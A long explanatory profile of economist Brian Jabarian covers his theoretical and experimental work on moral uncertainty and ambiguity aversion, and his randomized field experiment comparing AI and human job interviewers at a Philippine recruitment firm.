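# Brian Jabarian: from decision theory under moral uncertainty to field experiments on AI in hiring

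## Training, posts and collaborators

Brian Jabarian is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence changes work, firms and labour markets. At Carnegie Mellon University he holds an assistant professorship in Heinz College, which covers information systems and public policy, and a courtesy post in computer science. He announced on his website that he would move there in September 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!*, a page of biographies for a research programme he joined that year, already lists Carnegie Mellon as his institution. Before that he worked at the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, where he held the Howard and Nancy Marks fellowship and was a principal researcher in the Roman Family Center for Decision Research.

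Jabarian earned two doctorates in Paris in 2023, one in economics and one in philosophy, both on moral uncertainty. Most press coverage of him, however, concerns one experiment in which an AI system interviewed real job applicants.

### Two doctorates on moral uncertainty

Suppose an official has to decide how much a country should spend on cutting carbon emissions. The official may not know how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, or what damage the warming will do. This is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts, and better measurement can reduce it. The official may also not know how much weight to give the welfare of people born in 2150 relative to that of people alive today, which no climate model can settle. This is normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what is valuable or right. When the values are moral ones, as they are here, philosophers usually call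 it moral uncertainty.

Jabarian's philosophy thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023), examines what we should do when we are uncertain about what we should do. The first "should" concerns how to choose sensibly while torn between moral views, and the second refers to those views.

According to his Chicago Booth profile, Jabarian took a first degree in philosophy and a master's in economics at Aix-Marseille University between 2013 and 2015, then a master's in the philosophy of science at the London School of Economics in 2017. Two of his earlier teachers, Alan Kirman and Miriam Teschl, had sent him to London to study with the philosopher Richard Bradley. Bradley introduced him to the current literature on moral uncertainty and then pointed him towards a doctorate in economics.

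Jabarian wrote doctoral theses in both economics and philosophy. He enrolled at the Paris School of Economics in 2017/2018, with the economist Jean-Marc Tallon as supervisor, and defended *The Economics of Moral Uncertainty* on 12 July 2023, according to Paris School of Economics' *Brian Jabarian*. He defended his philosophy thesis at Panthéon-Sorbonne University that September; its two title pages give different dates, the 20th and the 22nd. Laurent Jaffro, a professor of moral philosophy there, supervised the philosophy thesis with Franz Dietrich. Jaffro had encouraged Jabarian to train in both fields from the start of his master's studies at the Sorbonne.

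Dietrich is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and works on formal decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose. He and Jabarian wrote three papers from the first part of the thesis, and the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published one of them in 2022.

The other senior figure in this period was Marc Fleurbaey, an economist who works on how to measure and compare people's welfare. Fleurbaey invited Jabarian to Princeton, where he was a visiting student from 2018 to 2020, and guided the empirical second half of the philosophy thesis. In it, Jabarian aimed to establish with survey evidence that ordinary people are uncertain about values, and much of the work went into finding out how to ask them. The Princeton Survey Research Center gave a grant and helped set up focus groups with US citizens. Jabarian ran further groups with philosophers,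 psychologists and economists at a weekly seminar he and Fleurbaey organised. During a stay at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, he also interviewed policymakers from Brookings, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. By 2023 Fleurbaey held a CNRS research post and a chair at the Paris School of Economics, and he and Bradley both sat on the thesis jury.

Jabarian calls this approach "operationalisation". It means taking a concept whose practical meaning is unclear and giving it a procedure for making decisions, along with some evidence that it matters outside philosophy. This is an unusual aim for a philosophy thesis, and it makes his later move into field experiments a somewhat smaller change than the new subject suggests.

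### The Global Priorities Institute, Forethought and effective altruism

The Global Priorities Institute was a research institute at the University of Oxford where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. According to its own account, it opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

Jabarian visited the Global Priorities Institute and spoke there, but there is no record of him holding a post. His thesis lists the institute among the places he visited, alongside the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, New York University and the Australian National University. He was on the programme twice at the institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (July 2019). One talk presented the design and early pilot results of his Normative Uncertainty Survey. The other, with Zoë Hitzig, then a doctoral student in economics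 at Harvard, was about whether tax deductions for charitable giving make a tax system fairer or more efficient. By his own account, he also took part in the institute's early-career conference programme and was a mentor in its scheme for young economists.

His fellowship came from a separate body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which organised the 2019 workshop jointly with the institute. Forethought's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists him among the 2019 fellows returning for 2020, but he dates the fellowship to 2018.

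In his thesis, Jabarian acknowledges intellectual and financial support from the philosopher William MacAskill and the Forethought Foundation, from Effective Ventures (a charity that housed several projects of the effective altruism movement) and from an economics centre at the Sorbonne. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, which tries to work out with evidence and argument how to do the most good. He was also on the institute's staff, so it is easy to misattribute the funding to the institute, but Jabarian thanks the institute only for a visit.

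Jabarian benefited from this movement and for a while was also an organiser in it. In May 2022 he announced, in *Introducing EAecon* (2022), a project to bring together economists interested in effective altruism, supported by a major grant from the events programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its first event was a two-day retreat in England that July for about thirty people, from undergraduates to senior economists. *EAecon Retreat 2022* (2022) names him as founder and full-time director.

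Many people at the institute worked on longtermism, the idea that the best actions now may be mostly those with the best effects on the very distant future, because the future could contain so many lives. Some of them also wrote about the danger that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Jabarian has made no known public statement for or against longtermism, or about catastrophic risk from AI.

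When he launched the economists' project, Jabarian wrote that funding from the movement had let him pursue research he thought useful for future generations, which suggests some sympathy with longtermism. But many people care about future generations without thinking that the far future outweighs everything else, and the retreat's programme explicitly included work that was not longtermist. His profile on the movement's online forum, where he offers help with global priorities research and career advice, is no clearer evidence of his view. His Chicago profile lists the "ethical, institutional, and welfare consequences" of AI among his interests, but his studies of AI are about hiring, writing and decision-making.

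### From research tool to research subject

Jabarian finished his philosophy thesis in 2023, when he was about to start at Chicago. In the acknowledgements, he wrote that he wanted to use his time there to move from the philosophy of moral uncertainty to its economics. He also planned to work on styles of thinking, how people experience things, and "scientific methods and technologies", but he did not list AI.

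AI first entered his work through that last item, as a research tool. In 2024 he released two papers, both written for an encyclopedia of experimental social science, on using large language models in behavioural economics. These models are the systems trained on huge amounts of text that power chatbots. One paper is about internal validity and the elicitation of mental models. An experiment has internal validity if the difference it finds comes from what the experimenter changed, and not from something else, such as participants misreading the instructions. A mental model is a person's own picture of how a situation works, including what they take a question to be asking. The companion paper covers "synthetic" mental models, which a language model generates in place of a human participant, and how far data generalise.

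Jabarian was the lead author of a short 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, "The next generation of experimental research with LLMs", written with two much more senior experimental economists, Gary Charness and John List. List, a Chicago economist, is well known for running experiments outside the laboratory.

When designing an experiment, a researcher can have a language model draft instructions and look for ambiguous wording. During the experiment, the model can answer participants' questions, and afterwards it can sort thousands of free-text answers that would take assistants weeks. But the model may explain the task slightly differently to different people, or sort answers with a consistent slant that nobody notices. If it replaces the participants altogether, its answers may not be the ones people would have given. These worries were fairly familiar to Jabarian, who had spent two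 years at Princeton working out how to ask Americans about their moral doubts.

The larger change was that Jabarian began studying AI itself. His "job market paper", the one paper a young economist chooses to represent them when applying for posts, dates this change fairly well. His Paris page lists an experiment with Simon Lazarus on how people bet when they don't know the odds, while his Chicago page lists "Voice AI in Firms: A Natural Field Experiment on Automated Job Interviews", written with Luca Henkel.

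A natural field experiment is a randomised experiment in a real setting, with people who are doing what they would do anyway and were not recruited as research subjects. Job applicants, for example, are just trying to get the job, while laboratory volunteers know that a researcher is watching and may behave accordingly. Because treatments are assigned at random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. The drawback is that the researcher needs an organisation willing to randomise how it treats its own applicants or customers.

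In a broadcast carried by Connecticut Public (2025), Jabarian said that it took him three to four years to find a firm willing to collaborate, and that most of those he approached never replied. The firm that agreed was PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting company. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian set up the partnership.

If his recollection is right, the search had begun by about 2021 or 2022, while he was still writing about moral uncertainty and just before or during his time organising retreats for effective altruists. So the two phases of his career overlap more than the dates of the papers suggest. It's less clear what he was offering at the start. Spoken AI systems good enough to run a whole job interview barely existed then, so he may have first approached firms about something broader.

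Jabarian's collaborators changed as his research subject did. Henkel, an assistant professor of finance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, uses experiments to study financial and charitable decisions and, more recently, automation. Pëllumb Reshidi, an economist at Florida State University, studies how information spreads and is distorted among people and institutions. He has written with Jabarian about letting job applicants choose their interviewer. Jabarian has also studied software that tries to detect AI-written text with Alex Imas, a behavioural economist.

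Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* presented the interview study as the first of many. Jabarian and the economist Andrew Koh are also studying how humans and AI learn from each other in job interviews, and had finished collecting their field data by the time of the Chicago profile. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* (2026) lists Jabarian, Henkel and Reshidi together, and their joint project is to design hiring systems in which AI agents handle the whole process. Jabarian's other backers include Schmidt Sciences, two research centres at the University of Chicago and Google Cloud, which, like Microsoft, sells AI systems to firms.

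Critical thinking is one subject from the older work that Jabarian has kept since the move. The English version of the philosophy thesis has the subtitle *A Framework for Critical Thinking in an Uncertain World*, and Jabarian later wrote on critical thinking with the economist Elia Sartori. The Chicago profile also lists a natural field experiment in Saudi Arabia, with List and four others, which was still at the pilot stage and studies how critical thinking affects people's results in education and at work.

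## Early work: choosing under moral uncertainty and unknown probabilities

Before he studied hiring, Jabarian studied how hard it is to make decisions without knowing which values are right or what the odds are. He used mainly mathematics to study uncertainty about values, in his papers with Dietrich, and online experiments with paid participants to study uncertainty about odds.

### Averaging over moral views

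A standard method for choosing when the facts are uncertain is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Several philosophers, including MacAskill, have proposed extending this to moral views by multiplying the value an option has on each view by your confidence in that view and adding up the results. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, pointed out that this is only one of several versions. Most real choices involve uncertainty about both facts and values, and there is more than one way to average over both.

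In their model, an option $a$ is a lottery that gives each possible outcome $x$ a probability $a(x)$. A valuation $v$ is a possible standard of value that assigns a number to every option and every outcome. It could be a whole moral theory, such as utilitarianism, or one setting of a theory, such as a particular rate for discounting future welfare. The agent's confidence that $v$ is correct is $\Pr(v)$, and these confidences sum to one. An outcome paired with a valuation is a "world", in which nothing remains uncertain. Under option $a$, that world has probability $a(x)\Pr(v)$.

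Economists often start from "states of the world", such as flood or no flood. Dietrich and Jabarian reject adding the moral truth to each state, because standard theory keeps beliefs about states separate from the values of consequences. If a state included the moral truth, it would fix how valuable each consequence was, so states and values could no longer vary independently.

The usual proposal, which they call Standard Expectationalism, values the whole lottery under each valuation and then averages:

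$$EV_{\text{stan}}(a)=\sum_{v}\Pr(v)\,v(a)$$

Ex-Post Expectationalism starts from worlds in which everything is settled. It takes the value of the outcome in each world and averages over the worlds:

$$EV_{\text{post}}(a)=\sum_{(x,v)}a(x)\Pr(v)\,v(x)$$

Ex-Ante Expectationalism leaves everything open. It first works out the option's value prospect $p_a$, which lists the levels of value the option might reach and the probability of each, counting both factual and moral doubt. It then applies each valuation to that prospect:

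$$EV_{\text{ante}}(a)=\sum_{v}\Pr(v)\,v(p_a)$$

To apply $v$ to a prospect, you find an option that would have the same prospect if $v$ were certain to be correct, and use the value $v$ gives that option. The model assumes that such an option always exists and that all such options have the same value under $v$.

Standard Expectationalism is a hybrid because it settles the moral question before valuing the option but leaves the facts open. Reverse Expectationalism does the opposite, fixing the outcome $x$, working out the prospect $p_x$ of values that this outcome might have, and averaging $v(p_x)$ over the worlds. There are many more hybrids, one for each way of dividing the worlds into groups. You imagine learning only which group you are in, and you value what is still uncertain.

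Suppose a town council can afford one project and is evenly split between the view that wild nature is valuable in itself and the view that only benefits to people count.

- Protecting a remote wood has a known result, worth 4 on the nature view and 0 on the people-only view.
- A flood barrier works if the ground is firm and fails if it is soft, and each is equally likely. Both valuations give success 4 and failure 0.
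- Road repairs are certain to succeed, and both valuations give them 1.5.

Both valuations are also risk-averse, so a gamble is worth less than the average of its possible values. Suppose, for example, that the rule is to average the square roots of the possible values and square the result. A fifty-fifty gamble between 4 and 0 is then worth $\left(\tfrac{2+0}{2}\right)^2=1$, which is less than the average of 2.

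| Version | Wood | Barrier | Repairs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Wood |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Barrier |
| Ex-Post | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Wood or barrier |
| Ex-Ante | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Repairs |

The wood and the barrier each have a value of 4 or 0 with equal probability, but the wood's risk is moral and the barrier's is factual. Standard Expectationalism gives the wood its full expected value, $\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot0=2$, but gives the barrier only 1, because each valuation of the barrier already includes a deduction for factual risk. Reverse Expectationalism deducts only for moral risk, Ex-Ante deducts for both kinds, and Ex-Post deducts for neither. Dietrich and Jabarian use the same values for the two risky options in their example.

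All the versions agree on one condition. A valuation is of "von Neumann–Morgenstern type", after the founders of modern utility theory, if it values every lottery at exactly the average value of its outcomes:

$$v(a)=\sum_x a(x)\,v(x)$$

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions give the same answer if and only if the agent has zero credence in every valuation that lacks this property. If every valuation simply averages, averaging in one step or in stages gives the same result. But if the agent has any credence in a valuation that adds a risk penalty, only some versions will include the penalty.

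For the versions to converge, the agent has to be certain that an option's value is itself an average, and not just some number that puts the options in the same order. This is stricter than the condition given in *expected value under normative uncertainty*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier draft, which is that expected utility theory is true. It also isn't enough for the valuations to obey the usual axioms of rational choice. The council's two valuations obey them, since they rank lotteries by an average of square roots, and the versions still disagree. Economists and philosophers have argued since the exchange between John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen about whether value must be an average, so few people can claim the certainty that the theorem requires.

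### Should moral risk count as risk?

In an earlier version under the same title, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) went further and defended one theory under certain conditions, which they called the "impartial value theory". This theory corresponds to Ex-Ante Expectationalism and takes its attitude to risk, whether about facts or values, from the valuations the agent finds credible.

The council example shows why this might appeal. Every valuation in which the council has any confidence is risk-averse, so it is certain that risk aversion is correct. Yet Standard Expectationalism makes it risk-neutral about the moral gamble on the wood. That neutrality comes from the formula and has no support in the council's beliefs. Dietrich and Jabarian objected that this imposes an ad hoc attitude to risk on the agent.

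One can object that the council's valuations give it reason to be careful with gambles over floods and money, but it doesn't obviously follow that it should be equally careful about betting on the wrong morality. The authors' support for the impartial theory also weakened. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, the 2019 version, describes impartiality about risk as "a natural default" when there is no convincing argument for another attitude. The published article sets that defence aside. It also leaves open what impartiality requires of someone who is unsure whether risk aversion is right, a doubt that must be common. The authors left these questions to a separate paper on risk attitudes, which was still a draft available on request when Jabarian finished his philosophy thesis in 2023.

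A more basic objection applies to every version. Averaging across moral views only makes sense if their numbers are on a common scale, and it isn't clear what would make 4 units of value for a utilitarian equal to 4 units for someone who thinks some acts are simply forbidden. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has criticised the approach along these lines, and the forum post calls the assumption a major limitation. Dietrich and Jabarian concede that their assumptions about comparing values are "strong and debatable", but reply that comparison is easier between similar valuations, such as two degrees of concern about inequality, and that some versions need less of it. Standard Expectationalism only requires that gains be comparable. If you add 10 to every number on the people-only view, each option's average rises by 5 and the ranking stays the same. The impartial theory, which Dietrich and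 Jabarian once favoured, requires more comparability, because the same change would turn the wood from a gamble between 4 and 0 into one between 4 and 10, which is a different risk.

Dietrich and Jabarian connect an alternative to averaging with an older debate in political philosophy. Harsanyi and John Rawls each asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be in society, or what values they would have. Harsanyi favoured maximising expected utility, and Rawls favoured making the worst case as good as possible. The council could follow Rawls and judge each project by its lowest value on any credible view. The wood would then score 0, the barrier 1 and the repairs 1.5. This method requires no probabilities for moral views, but it lets a view held with 1% confidence lower a project's score as much as one held with 99%.

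### The two-ball bet

Jabarian's best-known experiment from this period is about unknown probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, as distinct from risk, where the probabilities are known. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and win if it matches the colour you bet on. People generally prefer to draw from the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. They can't be acting on a definite estimate of the unknown urn, because anyone who expected few red balls in it should prefer it when betting on blue. They may instead worry that it holds few balls of whichever colour they pick.

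Jabarian proposed a bet in 2019, in a post on the philosophy blog PEA Soup about the moral costs of ambiguity aversion, that removes this worry. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again from the same urn, and you win if the two colours match. If the share of red balls is $p$, the chance of winning is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The squared term can't be negative, so the chance never falls below one half. It is 50% for an evenly split urn, $0.36+0.16=52\%$ for a 60/40 urn, and 100% for an urn with balls of only one colour. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good as the known one, and better unless it is evenly split.

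In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) tested this on 708 Americans who passed checks on attention, comprehension and consistency, out of a sample of 880 chosen to match the population by age and gender. A winning bet paid $3. For each bet, participants went down a list of sure payments in ten-cent steps and marked where they would rather take the money than play, so they never chose between urns directly. Three of their bets, picked at random, were for real money.

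In the main comparison, 55% of participants preferred one draw from the known urn to two draws from the unknown urn, even though the single draw had worse odds. When both bets took two draws, 44.6% preferred the known urn. One known draw wins half the time, as do two, but it is a simpler bet. On average, participants valued one known draw at 118 cents, two known draws at 110 cents and two unknown draws at 101 cents. About half of the 17-cent gap between the highest and lowest values therefore comes from adding a second draw to the known bet, which involves no ambiguity. The other half, between 8 and 9 cents, is still too large to be chance, and it is the better measure of ambiguity aversion.

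### Did people understand the bet?

One possible explanation is that participants didn't realise that a lopsided urn helps them. Jabarian and Lazarus tested this by giving 179 of them extra two-ball bets with partial information about the urn. On average, participants valued the bet at 99 cents when the urn held 40 to 60 red balls, 132 cents when it held 60 to 100, and 208 cents when it held 95 to 100. Allowing for ties, 147 of the 179 valued the three bets in the right order.

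The group showed the paradoxical preference no less than everyone else, even though this practice might have taught them to value the fully unknown urn more highly. Only half of them saw the practice bets first, so the test could have missed a small effect. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) says the participants seemed to understand the mechanism but did not apply it to the original problem. That fits the paper's conclusion that people dislike ambiguity in itself. It would also fit if people saw that 95 red balls are better than 60 but never worked out that an even split is the worst case. Jabarian and Lazarus note that in a similar experiment by Christoph Kuzmics and colleagues, such choices became rarer after participants watched explanatory videos, so confusion probably plays some part.

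A second possible misunderstanding is harder to dismiss: participants might have thought that someone refilled the unknown urn between draws. If the first urn were 60% red and the refilled one 40% red, the chance of a match would be $0.24+0.24=48\%$, and avoiding the bet would be ordinary ambiguity aversion. To check, the experimenters asked 192 people to value a bet with one draw from each of two separate unknown urns. Someone who believed in refilling should value this the same as two draws from one unknown urn, and the average values were less than two cents apart. The authors acknowledge that they can't rule the belief out, but think it less likely because participants did so well with the lopsided urns. This defence is weak because someone who believed in refilling would put those three urns in the same order.

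Better evidence comes from bets that mix the urns. If one ball comes from the known urn, the chance of a match is exactly 50% whatever the other urn contains, and refilling makes no difference. Participants still valued these bets below two draws from the known urn. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper that participants may not have noticed that the known urn cancels out the uncertainty.

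Complexity is another possible explanation. The 2022 version reports on bets from an urn whose contents a lottery decides, with every mix from 0 to 100 red balls equally likely. Anyone can calculate the odds, so these bets are not ambiguous, and two draws match 67% of the time. Yet participants valued a bet on two matching draws about as low as the ambiguous two-ball bet, with no statistically clear difference. People who disliked the ambiguous two-ball bet also tended strongly to dislike a one-ball bet on the lottery urn, with a correlation of 0.95. Part of that correlation is built in, because both measures use the same person's value for the simple known bet. But the low value of the 67% bet makes it hard to tell a dislike of ambiguity from a dislike of bets that take effort to work out.

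Either way, the standard models of ambiguity aversion have trouble explaining the result. In the maxmin model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a cautious person considers every mix the urn might contain and judges the bet by the worst. In Ellsberg's version the worst mix has no balls of your colour, so you avoid the unknown urn. In the two-ball version the worst mix is an even split, which is as good as the known urn, so even the most pessimistic person should be indifferent. In models that also give some weight to the best case, the unknown urn is more attractive than the known one. These models fit the result only if people hold beliefs that contradict the instructions, such as the belief in refilling. Economists have used models of this kind to estimate the social cost of carbon and to explain returns on shares. Jabarian and Lazarus suggest that such policy work may need revising,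 though a 9-cent difference in the value of a $3 bet is limited evidence for that.

### Critical thinking and climate policy

The two-ball study is the first chapter of Jabarian's economics thesis, *The Economics Of Moral Uncertainty*. The second chapter, based on work with Sartori, reports an online experiment with 706 people that tested how the presentation of an issue affects critical thinking. Participants saw the same facts in different visual designs and writing styles. Formats of intermediate length, like a Facebook post, prompted the most critical thinking, mainly among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard.

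The thesis uses "critical thinker" to mean anyone aware that an issue has more than one side, however well they weigh those sides. It also argues that a larger share of critical thinkers would make surveys and elections more efficient but might make them more biased. In statistics, an efficient survey gives a precise answer from few respondents, and a biased one leans consistently in one direction.

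The third chapter returns to moral disagreement, with a climate-economy model that grew out of Jabarian's work with Fleurbaey. People disagree about how much inequality matters, which affects how a government should share out the costs of climate policy. The model, NICERIU, combines their views using "equally distributed equivalents". Suppose one person earns $10,000 and another $90,000. Someone who doesn't mind inequality would consider this as good as both earning the average, $50,000, while someone who strongly dislikes it might consider it only as good as both earning $30,000. Expressing each view as an amount of income gives the views a common unit, which eases the theory's problem of comparing them. The model must still assume that worldviews are comparable to some minimal degree.

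Jabarian calibrated the model with a representative survey of 500 Americans. When he gave the worldviews equal weight, the best tax policy was close to what one particular worldview alone would recommend. Equal weighting is itself a moral choice, and a survey of Americans leaves out most of the people climate change affects.

### Towards the economics of moral uncertainty

The theorem about moral views holds for any agent who fits the model, but the council can't use it to decide whether to protect the wood or mend the roads. The online experiments measure what people choose, but little in the participants' lives depended on a $3 bet or a mock Facebook post. Jabarian couldn't learn from either method how people handle uncertainty when a job or a large sum is at stake.

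In his philosophy thesis, Jabarian announced his move to the economics of moral uncertainty. He wrote that he wanted to imagine possible futures for humanity and use economic methods to assess whether they were feasible and what they would mean for policy.

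## The field experiment on AI job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel ran their experiment inside a working recruitment firm, where people had far more to lose than a $3 bet. They reported the first results in a version of *Voice AI in Firms* dated 18 August 2025 and revised the paper in 2026.

### The firm and its applicants

PSG Global Solutions recruits staff for other companies and belongs to Teleperformance, a large outsourcing group. In the Philippines it hires people to handle customer service for American and European clients. The jobs in the experiment paid about $280 to $435 a month and required good English and a willingness to work changing shifts. Call centres lose workers quickly (up to 60% a year, by American estimates), so PSG is always hiring. It screens applicants mainly through the interview.

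Applicants who fill in a short online form then have a phone interview of 10 to 20 minutes, while those who walk into a recruitment centre meet a recruiter in person. Recruiters follow a guide with up to 14 topics, which begins with practical matters such as the commute, moves on to career goals and experience, and leaves time for the applicant's questions. Applicants then take a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviews the interview and the test scores and decides whether to make an offer. People who accept must still pass the client's checks and turn up for training, and many don't.

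PSG received 70,884 applications between 7 March and 7 June 2025 and randomised the 67,056 that were eligible. It assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a group that could choose between them. Most of that group chose the AI. The AI only conducted interviews, and human recruiters made every hiring decision in all three groups. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) set out their research questions in a preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, dated the day the experiment began.

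### How the AI voice agent works

An AI voice agent runs three systems in a loop. Speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a large language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into sound, setting its pronunciation, stress and pace. Each step adds a delay, and long pauses make a conversation awkward. The agent also has to handle background noise and different accents, and developers have to prevent the language model from producing fabricated or off-topic replies.

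PSG's agent, Anna AI, followed the recruiters' guide and could ask follow-up questions. It began each call by saying that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the decision.

In the August 2025 version of the paper, 7% of the AI interviews with transcripts ended in a technical failure, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel kept these applicants in the AI group when they compared results, so their main estimates include the effects of the failures and refusals.

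### Offers, starts and retention

The main results compare everyone whom PSG assigned to an AI interviewer with everyone whom it assigned to a human.

| Outcome (August 2025 version) | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Extra per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 103 |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 99 |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% | 80 |

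In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. All three differences are much too large to be due to chance. In a survey of 173 PSG recruiters after the experiment, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. Only 15% predicted more offers, and only 13% predicted better retention.

More offers normally lead to more starts even if a firm has lowered its standards, so the share of offers that turned into starts is better evidence that PSG hired well. At the human group's rate, the AI group's 103 extra offers would have produced about 67 extra starts, but it had 99 extra starts. Among people who accepted an offer, 73.1% of the AI group started work, compared with 68.8% of the human group, and 60.1% were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5%. Both are relative gains of about 6%. These comparisons are less secure than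 the main ones because PSG randomised applicants, and the people who reached this stage in each group may differ in other ways.

The 6% gain in retention applies to people who had accepted an offer, although Chicago Booth described it as applying to people who had started the job. By the paper's counts, 626 of the 763 starters in the human group stayed for a month, as did 2,172 of the 2,653 in the AI group, which is 82% in both cases. So the AI group's whole advantage at one month came from more people turning up and passing the checks.

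In the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. This matters because a firm can easily fill jobs with people who do them badly. In a November 2026 Chicago Booth Review video, *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian said that the retention advantage lasts up to four months and that 40% of people in both groups left voluntarily. In the paper's August 2025 version, about 59% of leavers in each group had left voluntarily and 41% had not, so he may have swapped the two figures. Either way, the share who left voluntarily hardly differs between the groups.

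### Controlled variance

In the 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel call their explanation "controlled variance". Recruiters share an interview guide but use it differently, and a recruiter who is thorough in the morning may skip questions when tired. Two applicants' interviews therefore differ partly because of the interviewers. The AI covers the guide in much the same way each time while still adapting its questions to the applicant, which should make applicants easier to compare. This fits older research showing that human interviewers judge talent better in structured interviews than in unstructured ones.

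It is less obvious why better information should lead to more offers, and not just to offers for different people. A simple model of screening gives one possible reason. Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and recruiters make an offer when their best estimate of someone's quality is above a bar $c$. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in interview results that reflects real differences in quality, with the rest being noise. The share of applicants who get an offer is then

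$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. When the bar is above the average applicant, a noisy interview leaves recruiters assuming that most people are close to average, and so not good enough. With the bar one standard deviation above the mean, raising $\rho$ from 0.50 to 0.55 raises offers from 7.9% to 8.9%. A modest reduction in noise could therefore produce an effect of about the size that Jabarian and Henkel found.

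The transcripts give this explanation some support. In the August 2025 version, half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Applicants also had more exchanges with the AI and used fewer fillers such as "uh-huh". In human interviews, both patterns are associated with more job offers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. In call-centre work, though, the way someone speaks is surely part of the job.

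But this evidence is correlational, because PSG randomised who conducted the interview, not how consistently they did it. Strong applicants give fuller answers, which make both a comprehensive interview and an offer more likely. In the human group, interviews that Jabarian and Henkel classed as comprehensive ended in offers 34 percentage points more often than others, but the gap shrank to under 10 points once they accounted for test scores and other differences. The AI's interviews were comprehensive 42% of the time, against 39% for the human interviewers. Multiplying that 3-point difference by the adjusted gap gives about 0.3 percentage points of extra offers, less than a third of the total effect.

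The AI also covered more topics partly because it ended fewer interviews early. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, while the AI did so in about 7% of cases. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off may have gone on to make a good impression, which would be a somewhat different benefit from consistency.

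Two findings about the recruiters fit the theory poorly. First, recruiters relied less on the AI's interviews than on human ones, though they should have relied on them more if the AI's interviews were more informative. Among walk-in applicants, an interview grade one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after a human interview and by about 4 after an AI interview, where recruiters gave more weight to the language test instead. Second, recruiters gave the AI's interviews fewer of the lowest grades and about as many of the highest, though better information should reveal more poor applicants and more excellent ones. Recruiters may trust a conversation more when they were part of it, but then it is harder to see how better information produced the extra offers.

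### How clean is the comparison?

Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They graded their own interviews, while a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant graded the AI's. A recruiter who has just had an awkward conversation may mark it more harshly than a colleague who reads the transcript. If so, part of the benefit comes from having different people interview and grade, and a firm could get that part without AI by having recruiters grade each other's interviews. The experiment didn't test this arrangement.

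Jabarian and Henkel reply that the same recruiters judged both kinds of interview and were told to apply the same criteria. Of the 61 recruiters who had reviewed enough of each kind, 69% made offers more often after AI interviews. A few enthusiasts therefore probably didn't produce the result, but this can't rule out a habit that most recruiters share. The later outcomes are more reassuring, because recruiters' grades don't determine whether someone turns up for training.

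The interview setting also differed for walk-in applicants, who met a human recruiter face to face but spoke to the AI by phone. Jabarian and Henkel point out that these applicants took the AI's call at the same recruitment centre. About three quarters of the applications in the main comparison were remote, and for those both interviewers used the phone. But the main analysis of grades uses the walk-in applicants, because remote recruiters did not have to record grades. Jabarian and Henkel say that those results generally hold in the full sample.

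The AI can also call at any hour, while a recruiter has to find a slot. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. The shorter wait could help PSG, since many applicants are also talking to its competitors. But recruiters then took much longer to decide after an AI interview (a median of 6.7 days) than after a human one (2.6 days). The whole process from application to first day was longer in the AI group, at 22 days compared with 19 in the human group.

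The findings on applicants' experience come from a survey that 14% of those invited completed. Respondents rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, although the AI felt less natural. In the AI group, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. Jabarian and Henkel worried that people might give flattering answers to get the job, so they randomly sent invitations either before or after the hiring decision. The answers did not differ between the two timings. This comparison doesn't rule out bias from people who disliked their interview and ignored the survey, and feeling discriminated against is only a rough guide to whether discrimination took place.

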